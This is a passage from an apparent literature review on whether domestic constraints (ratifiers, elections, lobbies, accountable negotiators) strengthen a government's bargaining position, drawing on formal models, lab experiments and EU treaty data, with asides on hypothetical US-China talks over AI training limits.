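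Leaders can avoid this trap in two ways. One is to ensure that the other leader would suffer little for breaking a promise. That leader's promise is then only an unsupported claim, and the split stays at 60–40. The other is to negotiate in secret, and Leventoğlu and Tarar suggest avoiding the trap as a reason to do so. Schelling had expected two governments that both feared a stalemate to agree on secrecy, and a government without a public of its own to try to keep the other side's public out of the talks. It is unclear which governments have a public that can bind them. Autocrats may be harder to punish than elected leaders, but some can lose their freedom or their lives, and whether public opinion can bind the Chinese government is a separate question.

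### Does a promise reveal anything?

Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, found that a costly promise doesn't solve the bluffing problem when the two sides can divide what they are arguing about, even though it might seem that only a leader with a strict ratifier would dare to make one. In their model, two states are on the brink of war, and one makes an offer without knowing how willing the other is to fight. It therefore faces the same choice as B between a small, risky offer and a large, safe one.

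If B took a promise of 70 points as proof that a leader's ratifier was strict, a leader with a lenient ratifier would make the same promise and collect the extra 20 points. The lenient ratifier's leader would be deterred from copying the promise only if it demanded more than B would ever concede, and a leader bound by such a promise gets no deal. In Tarar and Leventoğlu's model, the resolved state can prove its resolve only by promising so much that war follows anyway.

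But a promise can prevent failure without revealing anything about A's ratifier. Suppose A's leader promises at least 62 points whichever ratifier A has, and would rather have no deal than break the promise. B's lower offer must now be 62 instead of 50, which leaves B with 38. At a 25 per cent chance of a strict ratifier, that offer is worth 28.5 to B on average, less than the 30 it can keep for certain by offering 70. So B offers 70, and the talks always succeed.

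Tarar and Leventoğlu therefore describe public commitments as a tool of coercion. In this example, the promise raises A's average result from 37.5 points to 70 and cuts B's from 37.5 to 30. This supports the Schelling conjecture but undermines the common idea that tied hands help both sides by making their limits clear.

### Paying later or paying now

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways for a leader to back up a claim, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader who ties hands loses something only by backing down, while one who sinks costs spends money at the start, for example on mobilizing troops, and can't recover it whatever happens next.

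A's leader could reveal which ratifier A has by visibly giving up something worth 21 points before B makes its offer. A leader with a lenient ratifier wouldn't give up 21 points to gain 20, but one with a strict ratifier would, because the alternative is no deal. That leader would keep 49 of the 70 points B then offers. With the promise of 62, A got the same 70 points without giving anything up.

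This difference is consistent with one of Fearon's main results, that leaders do better on average by tying hands even though it creates a greater risk of war. He was writing about military crises, in which a leader who can't retreat may have to fight. In treaty talks, the corresponding risk is that the parties reach no agreement.

In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, meaning that they never pay or create a cost and then back down when challenged. He acknowledged that this is puzzling, because real leaders sometimes do bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered part of an answer. Mobilizing troops costs money and makes victory more likely if war comes, so it both sinks costs and ties hands, and in his model this makes bluffing possible. How people read such signals is a question for experiments. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking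 Costs, and Leader Attributes*, report that Israeli legislators saw both sunk costs and tied hands as signs of resolve.

In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) disputes that states tie their hands. Using evidence from Cold War crises and alliances, he argues that governments avoid binding commitments because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. A leader in treaty talks usually risks only a lost deal, so tying hands should be more tempting there than in Reiter's cases. His argument is still a good reason to check what a promise rules out. For example, a president who vows to protect national leadership in AI can still decide which limits would endanger it.

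### Why lasting deals invite holding out

A government can also make its claim to have a strict ratifier more credible by waiting. If A loses 2 points for each month without a deal, it loses 22 points in 11 months, which is more than the 20 points a bluffer could gain. A government that waits that long therefore probably does have a strict ratifier. If A loses only 1 point a month, it has to wait 21 months to provide the same evidence.

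Governments may hold out for better terms even when they have nothing to prove to the other side. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divided cooperation into two stages. Governments first choose among several possible agreements, and then they have to stop each other from cheating. Earlier theorists had stressed that cooperation is easier when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, because cheats then have more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agreed that this helps with enforcement, but he showed that it can make agreeing on terms harder, because governments have more reason to hold out for a better deal if it will last.

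Suppose one version of a treaty gives A 60 points a year and another gives it 50. The better version gives A 20 extra points over two years and 200 over twenty. A loses the same amount from a month without a treaty whether the treaty would last two years or twenty, so it has far more reason to wait for better terms when the treaty is longer. B has the same reason to wait for the terms it prefers, and each side may hold out in the hope that the other gives in first.

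In Fearon's numerical example, the better terms are worth 20 per cent more than the worse ones, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, the two sides take one year on average to agree, and the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63 per cent. By the same formula, leaders who discounted the future by 5 per cent a year would take two years on average, and the chance of agreement within the first year would fall to about 39 per cent.

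None of this applies if the governments expect each other to cheat, because they then have little reason to bargain seriously over terms that won't matter. Fearon warned that this can mislead people who study past negotiations. Serious talks mostly take place where enforcement looks feasible, so their records will make disputes over terms look like the main obstacle to cooperation and cheating look like a minor one.

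Fearon's examples include two rounds of world trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the US executive's negotiating authority from Congress was due to expire. The administration hadn't asked for an extension, which helped convince its partners that the deadline was real. In the Uruguay Round, the administration got an extension in 1991, and the new deadline also passed without a deal. These cases fit the argument but don't test it, because trade rounds are also complicated and governments need time to build support for them at home.

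The other side cannot easily tell a government that is holding out from one whose hands are tied, because both refuse a reasonable offer and both will probably blame someone at home. By Fearon's logic, governments would have more reason to hold out over a permanent ceiling on AI training than over the five-year cap Finke describes, as long as they expected the review after five years to reopen the terms.

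### Elections

Voters don't usually vote on an agreement, but they can remove the leader who signed it. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith 2022) shows when this threat has the same effect as a ratifier. In the model, a foreign power offers a deal to a country whose leader is either a dove, who values agreement highly, or a hawk, who values it less. An election follows, and the winner may then negotiate again.

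In the simple version, a deal can require no concessions, mild ones or harsh ones. The dove prefers the harsh deal to no deal, but the hawk does not. If the country has no deal after the election, the foreign power demands as much as the winner will accept, which means harsh terms for the dove and mild ones for the hawk. If the country has signed the harsh deal before the election, a victorious hawk can renegotiate it down to no concessions by threatening to leave, but a victorious dove can't because nobody would believe the threat.

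The effect of the election depends on how voters judge their leaders. They may look back and ask whether the leader's deal was better than nothing, or look ahead and ask what each candidate would obtain after the election. The numbers in Melnick and Smith's running example imply these changes in a dovish incumbent's chance of re-election, in percentage points, compared with an election in which the talks play no part:

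| Voters | No deal | Mild deal | Harsh deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| look back, and dislike the harsh deal | 0 | +14 | −19 |
| look back, and like any deal | 0 | +39 | +6 |
| look ahead | −33 | 0 | −44 |

Voters who judge leaders on past decisions and dislike the harsh deal act much like a strict ratifier. A dovish leader who cares enough about staying in office will refuse the harsh deal despite preferring it to no deal, so the foreign power is less likely to propose it. The Schelling conjecture therefore holds here even without a ratification vote.

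If voters like any deal, even the harsh one, the election puts the country at a disadvantage in the talks. The harsh deal then helps the dove win, and a dove who wins won't renegotiate it, so the foreign power demands it more often than it would if the talks had no effect on the election.

Voters who look ahead also make the dove bargain harder, for a different reason. They know the hawk could get better terms after the election, either by negotiating with no deal in place or by threatening to leave the harsh deal. The mild deal removes this advantage because neither candidate could change it, so the dove wants to sign it.

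A hawk in office has the opposite motive. Signing the mild deal would give up a 33-point advantage, so a hawk who badly wants to stay in power rejects it despite thinking it is a good deal. The hawk could gain more, 44 points, by signing the harsh deal and renegotiating after the election, though Melnick and Smith consider this less plausible. In their model, a dove can therefore get better terms than a hawk, contrary to the usual view that hawks have more bargaining power.

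Timing can cancel these effects. When an election is near, the foreign power often prefers to offer nothing and wait, because it might soon face a dovish president. If a president tells Beijing a month before an election that voters would never accept a certain limit on AI, Beijing may stop negotiating until after the election.

Melnick and Smith illustrate the two kinds of voter with the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. In 2016, an American voter looking back would have compared its terms with an Iran that continued to develop nuclear weapons, while one looking ahead would have asked what Donald Trump, who had attacked the agreement during the campaign, would do with it. Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Three years later Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, a harder-line president who wanted more sanctions relief before reviving it, so the deal and its collapse may also have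 changed whom the Americans had to negotiate with. The model leaves out this possibility because it treats the foreign power as a single actor with no elections of its own. It also assumes that both sides know each other's preferences, so it can't be used to study what happens when a leader lies about what voters want.

### Lobbies and security agencies

Lobbies and security agencies seldom have a vote on an agreement either, but a government may need their help to get it approved or carry it out. An AI company could fund the leader's opponents, persuade legislators who do have a vote, or contest every inspection of its data centres in court. An intelligence service could tell legislators that it could not detect cheating, and few of them would know enough to disagree.

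The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, could veto concessions to the Soviet Union during the arms race of the 1950s. Fearon replied in a footnote that the Chiefs have no formal power to block a president's initiatives, but that their testimony before Congress may in some circumstances amount to a veto.

It is hard to say whether the chiefs' objections constrained President Eisenhower, because he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, weren't eager for a deal themselves. Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and he was willing to wait for better terms.

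An outsider can look for several kinds of evidence that a lobby or agency has a real veto. It might control something the agreement depends on, such as access to a site or the intelligence needed for verification. The leader may have tried to overrule it before and failed. Opposition that began before the talks is again more convincing, although a group that the government roused on purpose can still bind it.

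The other side can also test an objection by meeting it. According to Fearon, when the US military complained about monitoring during the talks that led to the 1972 limits on Soviet and American missiles, it was often using a respectable objection to hide its dislike of the terms. A government that hears such a complaint can offer better monitoring. If the agency that complained then drops its opposition, the complaint was probably sincere. If it raises a new objection, it probably opposes the deal itself, and further concessions on monitoring won't help.

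### Five conditions for leverage

A domestic constraint of any kind, with or without a formal vote, has given a negotiator leverage if five conditions hold:

1. The negotiator wants a deal more than the domestic actor does. If they want it equally little, as Eisenhower and his generals may have done, the negotiator would have refused the same offers anyway.
2. The domestic actor can block the deal, either by voting against it or by withholding something that it needs.
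3. The other side believes this. When B put the chance of a strict ratifier at only 25 per cent, A's strict ratifier was real but produced no deal.
4. At least one deal remains that the domestic actor, the negotiator and the other side all prefer to failure. A ratifier who demands 60 points gains nothing against one who demands 45.
5. The terms move toward the constrained side, compared with what the same governments would have agreed without the constraint. The other four conditions don't guarantee this: a ratifier who insists on 40 points can meet them all and still leave the split at 50–50.

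## Experiments on constrained negotiators

An experiment can supply the comparison that real treaties lack, because the experimenter randomly assigns constraints to negotiators. A direct test of the Schelling conjecture would pair up negotiators and give a ratifier to neither side, one side or both. Each ratifier would be played by another person, who would need a reason to refuse poor offers, such as a payment if there is no deal. The experimenter would record how each pair split the money and how many pairs failed to agree.

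A ratifier can increase A's share of each deal but still lower A's average score if it makes more talks fail. Suppose that without a ratifier, A gets 50 of 100 points and the talks always succeed. With one, A gets 60 points from each deal, but a quarter of the talks fail and A gets nothing from those. A's average falls to 45. The ratifier would raise A's average only if fewer than one in six talks failed.

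No one seems to have run this test in a published experiment. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that experiments on commitment in bargaining are rare even in the simpler case where both sides know the stakes. The closest studies let negotiators bind themselves, have agents bargain for them, or make them answer to people who have no vote.

### Negotiators who bind themselves

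Chlaß and Miettinen paired 288 students in Jena, Germany, and asked each pair to divide 12 euros. One student, the proposer, made a single offer that the other, the responder, could accept or refuse. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. The students played 16 rounds, each with a new partner.

The experiment compared three sets of rules, with 96 students playing under each. Under the ordinary rules, responders chose the minimum they would accept, but proposers could not see it before making an offer. Under the one-sided rules, responders announced their minimum first and could not accept less. Under the two-sided rules, both players announced binding minimums at the same time, and the talks failed if the two minimums added up to more than 12 euros.

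A responder who cares only about money should announce a minimum of 10 euros, since the proposer would then get 2 euros with or without a deal. No responder did this, and the most common minimum was 6 euros, an equal split. Proposers under the ordinary rules demanded more for themselves, although they were in much the same position as responders who could commit, since both could make take-it-or-leave-it demands.

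Even with these modest minimums, responders earned an average of 1.24 euros more per round when they could commit. The advantage grew with practice, and by the end they were earning about 6 euros a round, compared with about 3.60 under the ordinary rules. Their gain cost the proposers almost nothing, since proposers earned about 6 euros under all three sets of rules.

Letting responders commit changed both the split and the number of deals. Under the ordinary rules, proposers offered about 40 per cent of the money on average, and the payoffs imply that roughly a quarter of the late games ended without a deal. When responders could commit, they got about half, and nearly every late game ended in agreement. The agreement rate was 21 percentage points higher under the one-sided rules than under the ordinary ones, and 26 points higher under the two-sided rules. Proposers got less from each deal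 but made more deals, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The higher share supports the Schelling conjecture, but the fall in failures probably depends on how visible the minimum was. Proposers under the ordinary rules had to guess what the responder would accept, and some guessed too low. With an announced minimum that the computer enforced, they did not have to guess. A statute already in force might similarly reduce uncertainty in treaty talks, but a warning about how senators will vote would leave much of it.

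The two-sided rules tested Schelling's fear that both sides might commit to incompatible positions. In theory, proposers should not commit, because they make the final offer and can match the responder's minimum once they see it. Setting a minimum of their own can only cause a clash. Most proposers committed anyway, but by the last rounds almost everyone on both sides was demanding 5 or 6 euros, so their demands rarely clashed.

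The negotiators needed practice to reach this result. Under the two-sided rules, agreement became about 2 percentage points more likely with each round, and responders made ambitious demands less often. Responders also asked for slightly less (about a third of a euro) than they did under the one-sided rules, which suggests that the other side's power to commit restrained them.

Chlaß and Miettinen favour two explanations for the responders' restraint. People may reward opponents who leave them good options, and they may dislike having much more or much less freedom of choice than the other side. In either case, a very greedy minimum could provoke a refusal even when refusing costs money. Models in which a ratifier can demand 99 points and get them leave out this reaction. A simple taste for equal shares doesn't explain the restraint, because proposers under the ordinary rules should then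 have been just as restrained. Random mistakes could account for the modest minimums under the one-sided rules, but not for both sides settling on half under the two-sided rules.

Real commitments can usually be broken. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum and a penalty for accepting less. If a responder announces a minimum of 6 euros with a penalty of 2 euros, accepting an offer of 3 euros leaves the responder 1 euro better off than refusing, so the proposer has little reason to offer 6. A penalty of 6 euros would make the threat to refuse credible, as a large enough bet did for Schelling's house buyer. Proposers did concede more to credible commitments, but many responders set their penalties too low.

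### Bargaining through an agent

A negotiator who binds themselves still makes every decision alone. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) added a third person to a similar take-it-or-leave-it game by letting players have a delegate bargain for them. A delegate whose pay depended on getting good terms could refuse offers that the player would have accepted, much as a strict ratifier might.

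Fershtman and Gneezy found that a delegate helped whichever side used one, as long as the other side could see how the delegate was paid. A responder's delegate can work as a commitment, because the proposer has to offer enough to satisfy the delegate. But proposers also got a larger share when they used a delegate, and Fershtman and Gneezy point out that commitment can't explain this. Responders may have been reluctant to punish a low offer when rejecting it would also hurt the proposer's delegate. If so, some of the benefit of using a delegate doesn't come from tied hands, and a test of the Schelling conjecture would have to separate the two effects.

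When the responder's delegate was hidden, the responder's share fell, apparently because proposers expected the delegate to accept lower offers than the responder would have. Schelling expected an invisible constraint only to be useless, but here it hurt the responder. A government whose legislature is hard to predict from abroad could have the same problem if foreign negotiators assume that the legislature will give in.

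These results concern how gains are divided, but agents may also make deadlock more likely. People who bargain face to face in laboratories nearly always find the available gains, while talks in the real world often break down. *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000) proposed that the difference arises because real negotiators usually act for someone else. If this is right, experiments without agents will understate how often constrained talks fail.

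Governments also give their negotiators mandates, which limit what they may offer. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, some proposers set an upper or lower limit on the offer that an intermediary could make. Others only suggested an offer, which the intermediary could ignore. After allowing for the offers that a limit rules out, limits and suggestions had about the same effect. A mandate may therefore influence a negotiator partly by showing what the government wants, even when the deal is well within the limit.

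Some negotiators falsely claim that someone else is in charge, even in a laboratory, where they have no voters to blame. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports a three-player game in which the proposer could delegate the decision to a third party or keep it and use the third party as a scapegoat. The proposer could send the responder a message about who had decided, but the responder couldn't check whether it was true. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it.

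### Answering to constituents

Psychologists have studied negotiators who must justify the result to the people they represent. These constituents can usually criticise or reward the negotiator but can't veto the deal, so the arrangement resembles an election more than a ratification vote. Accountability can also change the outcome without persuading the opponent of anything, because representatives who expect criticism may bargain harder.

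*Groups and solos in context* (O'Connor, 1997) confirmed earlier findings that people negotiating alone become more competitive when they are accountable to constituents. Team members shared the pressure, and each felt little responsibility for the result. Governments mostly send delegations, so experiments with lone negotiators may exaggerate the pressure officials feel, though a president or minister who personally signs the deal is closer to a lone negotiator.

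A deadline can make it harder for representatives to reach agreement. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) used a bargaining game based on chicken, in which each side does best by standing firm while the other yields, and both do badly if neither yields. Under time pressure, people negotiating for themselves became less competitive and reached more agreements, while representatives became more competitive and reached fewer.

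That result suggests that a deadline set by Congress to win concessions, like the one in the Kennedy Round, could make the other government's negotiators less willing to give way if that government also has to answer to critics at home.

Some experiments also vary what the constituents want. Students represent a union or a company, read messages from supposed constituents, and can win a bonus if those constituents approve the deal. When one side's constituents are hawkish and the other's are dovish, the representative with the hawkish constituents tends to get more. Talks tend to fail more often when both sides have hawkish constituents than when both have dovish ones. This pattern resembles the conjecture, including the risk of failure when both sides are constrained. However, the messages also tell representatives how to behave, so those with hawkish constituents may get more because they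 ask for more, whether or not their opponents believe their hands are tied.

### From students to governments

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a constraint, and they can also show where a model is wrong about how people behave. If students who could safely demand 10 euros settle for 6, a model that predicts 10 needs another assumption, and there is no obvious reason why that assumption should apply only to students.

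The size of the effects may not carry over to AI negotiations. Twelve euros have an obvious midpoint, which helped players coordinate under the two-sided rules. A ceiling on AI training has no midpoint that Washington and Beijing would both recognize as fair, because they start from different positions and would lose different things. If both governments publicly committed to a "fair" ceiling, they could easily choose incompatible figures.

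Students in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment also played 16 times and learned the result after each round. Governments rarely negotiate the same kind of treaty more than a few times, so they may never get the practice that made clashing demands so rare. The early rounds, when students made more ambitious demands and failed more often, are probably a better guide to how governments would negotiate.

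It is less clear how higher stakes would affect the results. A student who refuses an unfair offer loses only a few euros, so it is easy to refuse out of pride. A government that refuses an unfair treaty may give up far more, which should make it more willing to compromise, but its leaders might also lose office for accepting. Nobody can lobby a computer that blocks any offer below 6 euros, whereas a president can offer a senator something in return for a vote.

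### Legislators, voters and the price of approval

In a survey experiment, Yarhi-Milo and colleagues asked Knesset members and the Israeli public to judge different versions of a scenario. Both the legislators and the public read tied hands and sunk costs as signs of resolve. But legislators differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general views on foreign policy more than their military or political experience.

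A public commitment that convinces one foreign minister might therefore fail to convince the next, even if both are veterans who know the same facts. This is useful evidence on whether the other side will believe a constraint. But the Israelis judged a leader's resolve and did not bargain over terms, and someone can believe that an opponent's hands are tied and still refuse to concede.

Survey experiments have also examined which leaders can win domestic support for a deal. They address the saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that voters trusted Richard Nixon, a longstanding anti-communist, to make peace with a communist government. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found that hawkish leaders are better placed at home than doves to begin reconciling with an enemy. *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks, 2022) added that reconciliation also requires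 a favourable response from the adversary, and argued that hawks may have disadvantages abroad that offset their advantage at home.

If the Schelling conjecture is right, a dove's trouble at home should help the dove get better terms in the talks. Neither study tested this, because neither measured the terms that leaders obtain. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) suggest a reason to doubt it in *The Ratification Premium*, which uses a formal model and four arms control treaties, rather than an experiment, to examine what a dovish president has to give in return for the Senate's approval.

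In their model, the president knows whether an arms treaty is safe, but most legislators don't. A hawkish president would sign only a safe treaty, so the signature reassures these legislators. A very dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other country cheated, so legislators learn little from the signature. That president needs the support of a legislator who specializes in defence, and such specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues.

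The specialist can demand a concession in return for an endorsement, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Other legislators can still learn from an endorsement won this way, because they can see the concession and the specialist would demand a larger one to support an unsafe treaty. The president can avoid conceding by proposing smaller cuts or by risking defeat in the Senate. As the parties grow further apart, Democratic presidents have to concede more, which gives them more reason to use executive agreements, commitments a president makes without the Senate's two-thirds vote.

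Kreps and colleagues hold the foreign government's concession fixed, so their model can't show whether hawkish senators improve the terms abroad. They accept that a dovish president might use the senators to get better terms, and might even bring some of them into the talks to settle their demands early. But the senators can't credibly promise to make no more demands once the president has signed. Suppose their opposition raises the president's share from 50 points to 60, and they then demand a weapons programme that lowers that share by 15. The president ends up with 45, less than without the senators, although the foreign government has conceded 10 points.

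The treaties they studied suggest that such payments can be large. Barack Obama won approval for the New START treaty with Russia in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernization of American nuclear weapons, and Jimmy Carter had offered to raise defence spending to win votes for the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to either offer, so at least part of what the hawks gained came from their own president.

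## Statistical studies of treaties, EU laws and loans

Researchers cannot randomly assign domestic constraints to real governments, so they compare what governments with different constraints got from negotiations. Most have studied the European Union (EU), where many governments negotiate the same text at once and leave good records of what each wanted. They found some support for the Schelling conjecture in one treaty negotiation and very little in everyday lawmaking.

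### Measuring constraints, wishes and success

To test the conjecture, a researcher needs to know what each government wanted, what its ratifiers would have accepted, and how close the deal came to the government's wishes. Governments may exaggerate their public positions as a bargaining tactic, but there is some evidence that this problem is manageable. Slapin (2011), in *Veto Power*, compared 959 positions taken mostly from public documents with a separate data set based on confidential reports and expert surveys, and 84 per cent matched.

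Researchers usually work out what a legislature would accept by ranking its parties from most to least keen on a deal and counting seats until they reach the number needed for approval. They call the party at that point the pivot and treat its view as the whole legislature's.

Other researchers study what governments said, such as the public commitments they made during the talks on an EU constitution (Lenz, Dorussen and Ward 2007). These statements show that a government invoked a constraint, but not that it had one.

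Success is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody can observe the deal that a government would have got without the constraint. Researchers instead compare the actual deal with a baseline, such as an early draft, the rules already in force or a model's prediction, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result.

### The Amsterdam Treaty

The EU's fifteen members agreed on the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997. It changed EU rules on subjects from asylum to employment, and it needed the consent of every government and then ratification in every country. Governments were nervous about ratification because Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty, the Maastricht Treaty, in 1992.

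*In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002) studies 79 proposals for an EU treaty, using a European Parliament task force's record of each government's position. The talks started from an ambitious draft, which could not pass because seven governments, including the British, French and German ones, preferred the existing rules to the draft as a whole. After the negotiators dropped 39 of the proposals, all fifteen governments preferred the treaty to the existing rules.

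Hug and König inferred the ratifiers' views by combining each country's voting rule with an opinion survey from spring 1997. They assumed each party agreed with its supporters. They counted a parliament as a constraint in a policy area if fewer than half of the pivotal party's supporters wanted the EU to act there. In Finland, for example, the pivotal party on agriculture was the Centre Party, and only 9 per cent of its supporters wanted the EU to decide farming and fishing policy.

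This measure is rough because Hug and König used the same question about farming and fishing for a group of proposals that also covered energy, tourism, sport and taxation. A Finn who wanted the Finnish government to control fishing quotas might not have minded an EU policy on tourism.

The study measured a government's success by how much closer the final treaty came to its wishes than the draft had been. One point means moving one proposal from the opposite of what the government wanted to exactly what it wanted. A government gained about 5.7 points for each policy area in which only its parliament preferred the existing rules, and about 5.9 for each area in which only the government did. Where both did, it gained about 11.6, the sum of the other two figures. These estimates are imprecise because they cover only fifteen countries, and the figure for parliaments alone could plausibly lie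 anywhere between 1 and 10 points.

Taken at face value, this supports the conjecture, since countries with reluctant parliaments did better even when their governments weren't reluctant. But the result is puzzling, because in Hug and König's own model, a government that wants more integration loses when its parliament forces the negotiators to drop a proposal. The gains are totals for each country, so they may have come from areas where the parliament had no objection, and the data can't show that Finland did better on farming because of its farmers.

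Choosing the draft as the starting point matters even more. These are some of the distances Hug and König calculated between what governments wanted and the existing rules, the draft and the final treaty. The largest possible distance is 79, and a smaller distance is better for the government.

| Country | Existing rules | Draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26.0 | 53.0 | 24.8 |
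| Denmark | 28.8 | 50.3 | 18.8 |
| Germany | 34.3 | 44.8 | 30.0 |
| Netherlands | 41.4 | 37.6 | 18.6 |
| Belgium | 58.0 | 21.0 | 29.3 |

Compared with the draft, Britain gained 28 points and Belgium lost 8. But if the talks had failed, the existing rules would have stayed in force. Compared with those rules, Belgium gained almost 29 points and Britain barely 1. Sceptical governments look like the winners largely because the talks started from a draft they disliked. If the negotiators had started from the existing rules and added proposals one by one, the same treaty would have looked like a series of concessions by the sceptics.

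Denmark did fairly well, gaining 31 points over the draft and 10 over the existing rules. It ended up closer to its wishes than most countries did to theirs. But the Netherlands came just as close, even though its government had preferred the draft to the existing rules.

### Moderate and severe division

König and Slapin extended this work to proposals about the EU's institutions and procedures. They report 228 issues, 78 from the earlier study and 170 new ones. The last two numbers add up to 248, so at least one of the three is wrong, but Slapin confirms the total of 228 in his later book.

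König and Slapin's model treats a domestic constraint as patience. Two players take turns making offers, and a country whose parliament objects in five of six policy areas keeps five-sixths of a deal's value after each round of delay. A country with no such objections keeps nothing after a delay, so it accepts whatever the other side proposes first. König and Slapin then measured how far the predicted deal lay from the real treaty on a two-dimensional map of the governments' positions.

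On the policy issues, the best prediction came from a game between the European Parliament, which had no domestic constraints, and Finland, which had the most. It missed the treaty by 0.70 units. A simpler model, in which the European Parliament proposes its favourite among the deals that every government would accept, missed by 1.24. On the institutional issues, the simpler model did slightly better, missing by 1.01 against 1.09 for the best version with constraints. This fits the conjecture reasonably well, because national parliaments had far fewer objections to the institutional changes. Across the fifteen countries, König and Slapin counted 33 constraints on policy and five on institutions.

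The comparison is not a reliable test, though, because the two models differ in more than their treatment of parliaments, and equating objections with patience assumes from the start that constrained countries get more. Treating objections as patience also leads to some odd predictions. For example, the British parliament had no recorded objections on institutions, so the model predicts that Britain would accept the European Parliament's ideal outcome without resistance.

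König and Slapin also looked at divided governments, where the governing parties favoured integration in some area but the pivotal party in parliament did not. They expected division to help only if the government was less keen on integration than most other governments. Austria and Denmark met this condition on policy issues, and Denmark and Finland met it on institutions. All three ended up fairly close to the treaty, and Denmark was the closest of all on both kinds of issue. France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden had hawkish parliaments but keener-than-average governments, and all except Sweden ended up further away. König and Slapin concluded that countries with a hawkish parliament and moderate division tended to do best, while highly divided governments did poorly.

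This result fits the prediction of Milner and Rosendorff's model, but it rests on a handful of countries. Moderately divided governments were also, by definition, more content with the existing rules than highly divided ones. Because the treaty needed unanimity, a contented government could block changes whatever its parliament thought. Denmark also had an unusual advantage. Its constitution required either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum, and the other negotiators knew how much trouble it had had ratifying the Maastricht Treaty.

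Slapin later tested the unanimity explanation using all 228 issues. The number of governments that preferred the existing rules was the best predictor of whether a proposal survived, and the size of those countries made little difference. He also tested whether proposals were less likely to survive in areas where some national parliament was very hawkish. Proposals in the most hawkish area were an estimated 14 percentage points less likely to survive than those in the least hawkish area, but this difference could be due to chance.

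Slapin found some support for the conjecture when he estimated each country's influence separately. Sweden, which had the most hawkish parliament, ranked as the most influential, while Germany and the United Kingdom had almost no measurable influence. He also reported that the Swedish government got exactly what it wanted on 69 per cent of the issues, Denmark's on 66 per cent and the United Kingdom's on 60 per cent.

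Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the negotiators dropped 143 of the 228 proposals. A government that wanted no changes would have got its way 63 per cent of the time. Some of the recorded preferences are also guesses. Denmark's position was missing on 100 issues, and Slapin counted each gap as a preference for the existing rules because governments that were happier with those rules also left more gaps. Even so, the method counts every failed proposal on which Denmark's position was missing as a success for Denmark.

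### Everyday EU laws

The EU negotiates a new treaty once every few years, but it passes laws all the time. Ministers from the member governments decide on these laws in the Council, often together with the European Parliament. National parliaments don't ratify them, but a minister may still answer to a parliamentary committee that can issue instructions, or to an industry that can cause trouble at home.

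*Nash versus Schelling?* (Bailer and Schneider 2006) gives the example of an EU law on chocolate. Belgium, France and the Netherlands objected in 1999 to a plan to let manufacturers use vegetable fats other than cocoa butter, partly because their own chocolate makers feared British competition. The Belgian and French governments had delayed the law for years, but the EU eventually allowed the fats and let Britain and Ireland keep their milky household chocolate. Besides the delay, the chocolate makers' opposition won only a minor concession, a requirement that the fats come from developing countries.

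To see whether such cases are typical, researchers interviewed more than 150 experts about 66 proposed laws that the Council discussed in 1999 and 2000. The experts identified 162 disputed issues, placed each government's position and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, and estimated how much each government cared about each issue.

*Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) used these data to compare several versions of the Nash bargaining solution. The basic version uses only the governments' positions. Another gives up to three times as much weight to a government that faces a powerful parliamentary committee whose views differ from the cabinet's. The other versions add voting power, either alone or with how much each government cares about the issue. The paper also used the middle position on each issue as a benchmark prediction.

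| Information used | Average error (points) | Predictions within 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| middle position only | 27.2 | 39% |
| all positions | 21.0 | 43% |
| positions and domestic constraints | 22.9 | 39% |
| positions and voting power | 25.5 | 46% |
| positions, voting power and how much governments care | 19.5 | 45% |

Adding domestic constraints made the predictions slightly worse, and accounting for how much governments cared made them slightly better. The version that included voting power predicted more outcomes exactly than any other, but it was far off when it was wrong.

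If constraints worked as Schelling described, they should matter most when a single government can block a law. On the 39 issues where the Council had to be unanimous and the European Parliament could only give an opinion, the version with constraints was off by 16.1 points on average and the basic version by 16.3, a difference too small to mean anything. On another 12 issues that required unanimity, the version with constraints did worse.

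Bailer and Schneider had already tried several measures of constraint on the same laws. The best one combined the powers of domestic institutions with ideological differences. Ideology alone predicted poorly, and so did a measure based on whether governments had made threats. None of these measures predicted much better than a standard bargaining model. We would expect the weak result for threats if a government can claim to be constrained whether or not it is.

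These studies are evidence against a large general effect, but they don't show that constraints never help. The researchers predicted decisions that fifteen governments made together, and constraints in different countries can cancel out. Schneider and colleagues point out that when there are only two negotiators, a small difference in constraints can, in their model, move the deal almost all the way to the more constrained side's position.

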